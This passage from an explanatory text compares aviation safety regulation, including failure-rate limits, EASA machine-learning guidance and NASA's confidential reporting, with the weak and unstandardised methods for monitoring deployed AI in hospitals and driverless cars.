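Aviation regulators hold aircraft systems to a limit that no human pilot could meet. On a large airliner, a system failure that could destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause such a disaster. This standard is much older than modern AI and applies to any safety-critical system.

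Nobody can prove such a rate by flying, because 95% confidence would take three billion flight hours without a disaster, by the formula used earlier for driverless cars. Engineers instead analyse how each part can fail and add backups, so that a disaster would require several independent failures at once. This is difficult with a neural network, because nobody can list its separate parts and look up how often each one fails. A second copy of the same network is also no use as a backup if it makes the same mistake as the first.

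The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning in 2024. It covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and assumes that the model stops learning before approval. Applicants must define the conditions in which the system may operate and show that their training data represent those conditions. They must also decide which data to record in service, set thresholds for acceptable performance and look for trends that might reduce the safety margin. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more formal guidance for trustworthy AI.

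The EASA guidance calls for thresholds as well as data, so it is closer than the other rules to what the earlier examples suggested a hospital should do. But few learning systems have gone through the process, so it is too early to say how well it works.

When aviation regulators find a dangerous design fault, they act against the whole fleet, as California did with Waymo. They grounded the Boeing 737 Max worldwide in March 2019, after a second crash brought the death toll to 346. American authorities did not let it carry passengers again until late 2020. California acted earlier by comparison, without waiting for a crash.

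Airline passengers have less to prove than patients do. Under the Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, an airline must compensate passengers injured in an accident up to a fixed limit, whether or not it was careless. To claim, passengers don't have to establish whether the pilot or the software made the mistake. Since December 2024, the limit has been 151,880 special drawing rights (an international unit of account), or roughly $200,000. Above that limit, the airline is liable unless it shows that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely at fault.

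### Reporting mistakes without fear

Aviation also has a way to learn about errors that did no harm. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others in American aviation. NASA staff remove the names before sharing a report. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. EU law also protects aviation workers who report honest mistakes, and requires them to report certain serious events within 72 hours.

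NASA is a useful go-between because it doesn't punish pilots. It passes on the lessons, without the names, to the Federal Aviation Administration, which does punish them. This helps because, as Reason pointed out, people report near misses only if they trust that they won't suffer for it.

Hospitals could copy aviation's reporting arrangement for staff who nearly accepted an AI's mistake. It would be harder to copy for driverless cars, which have no pilot to write a report. The company has the recordings but may lose business if it shares them. Police, passengers and road workers can report what they see, but they will miss an incident on an empty road at night. Regulators therefore have to require companies to report near misses, as the UN rules begin to do with safety-related events.

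### Duties without agreed methods

A duty to monitor is useful only if companies know how to carry it out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 with government, industry and academic experts, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field has no trusted standards for monitoring methods or tools. Workshop participants wanted to know how to set a baseline for normal performance and how far a system could depart from it before someone had to act.

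Even basic responsibilities were unclear. Participants asked who should do the monitoring and who had to fix any problems it found. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another didn't know what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly. A hospital in that position could buy a good monitoring system and still lose weeks deciding who should respond to its alerts.

Hospitals and developers also each hold only part of the necessary information. A hospital can find out what happened to its patients but may know little about how the program works, and the developer may never learn the outcomes. Rao and colleagues cite privacy law and commercial contracts as obstacles to sharing outcomes. Participants also saw little incentive to report incidents, the problem aviation's confidential reporting system was designed to solve.

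These findings are a collection of views and don't show how common each problem is. The organisers took notes instead of recording the workshops, and focused on generative AI, such as chatbots. Makers of medical devices, who have had to monitor their products for decades, may be better prepared.

However, the research literature supports the main complaint. Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 tested the approach offline or in controlled conditions, and only nine tested it in live use. They also cite a review of healthcare AI that found little evidence or practical guidance on monitoring performance.

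Without an agreed method, a company can satisfy a monitoring rule and still notice a decline far too late. Article 72 requires a plan and regular analysis of performance, but it sets no maximum detection delay. A manufacturer could check 100 cases a month using a well-designed CUSUM at the strict setting used earlier, document every result, and still take nearly eight years to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6%.
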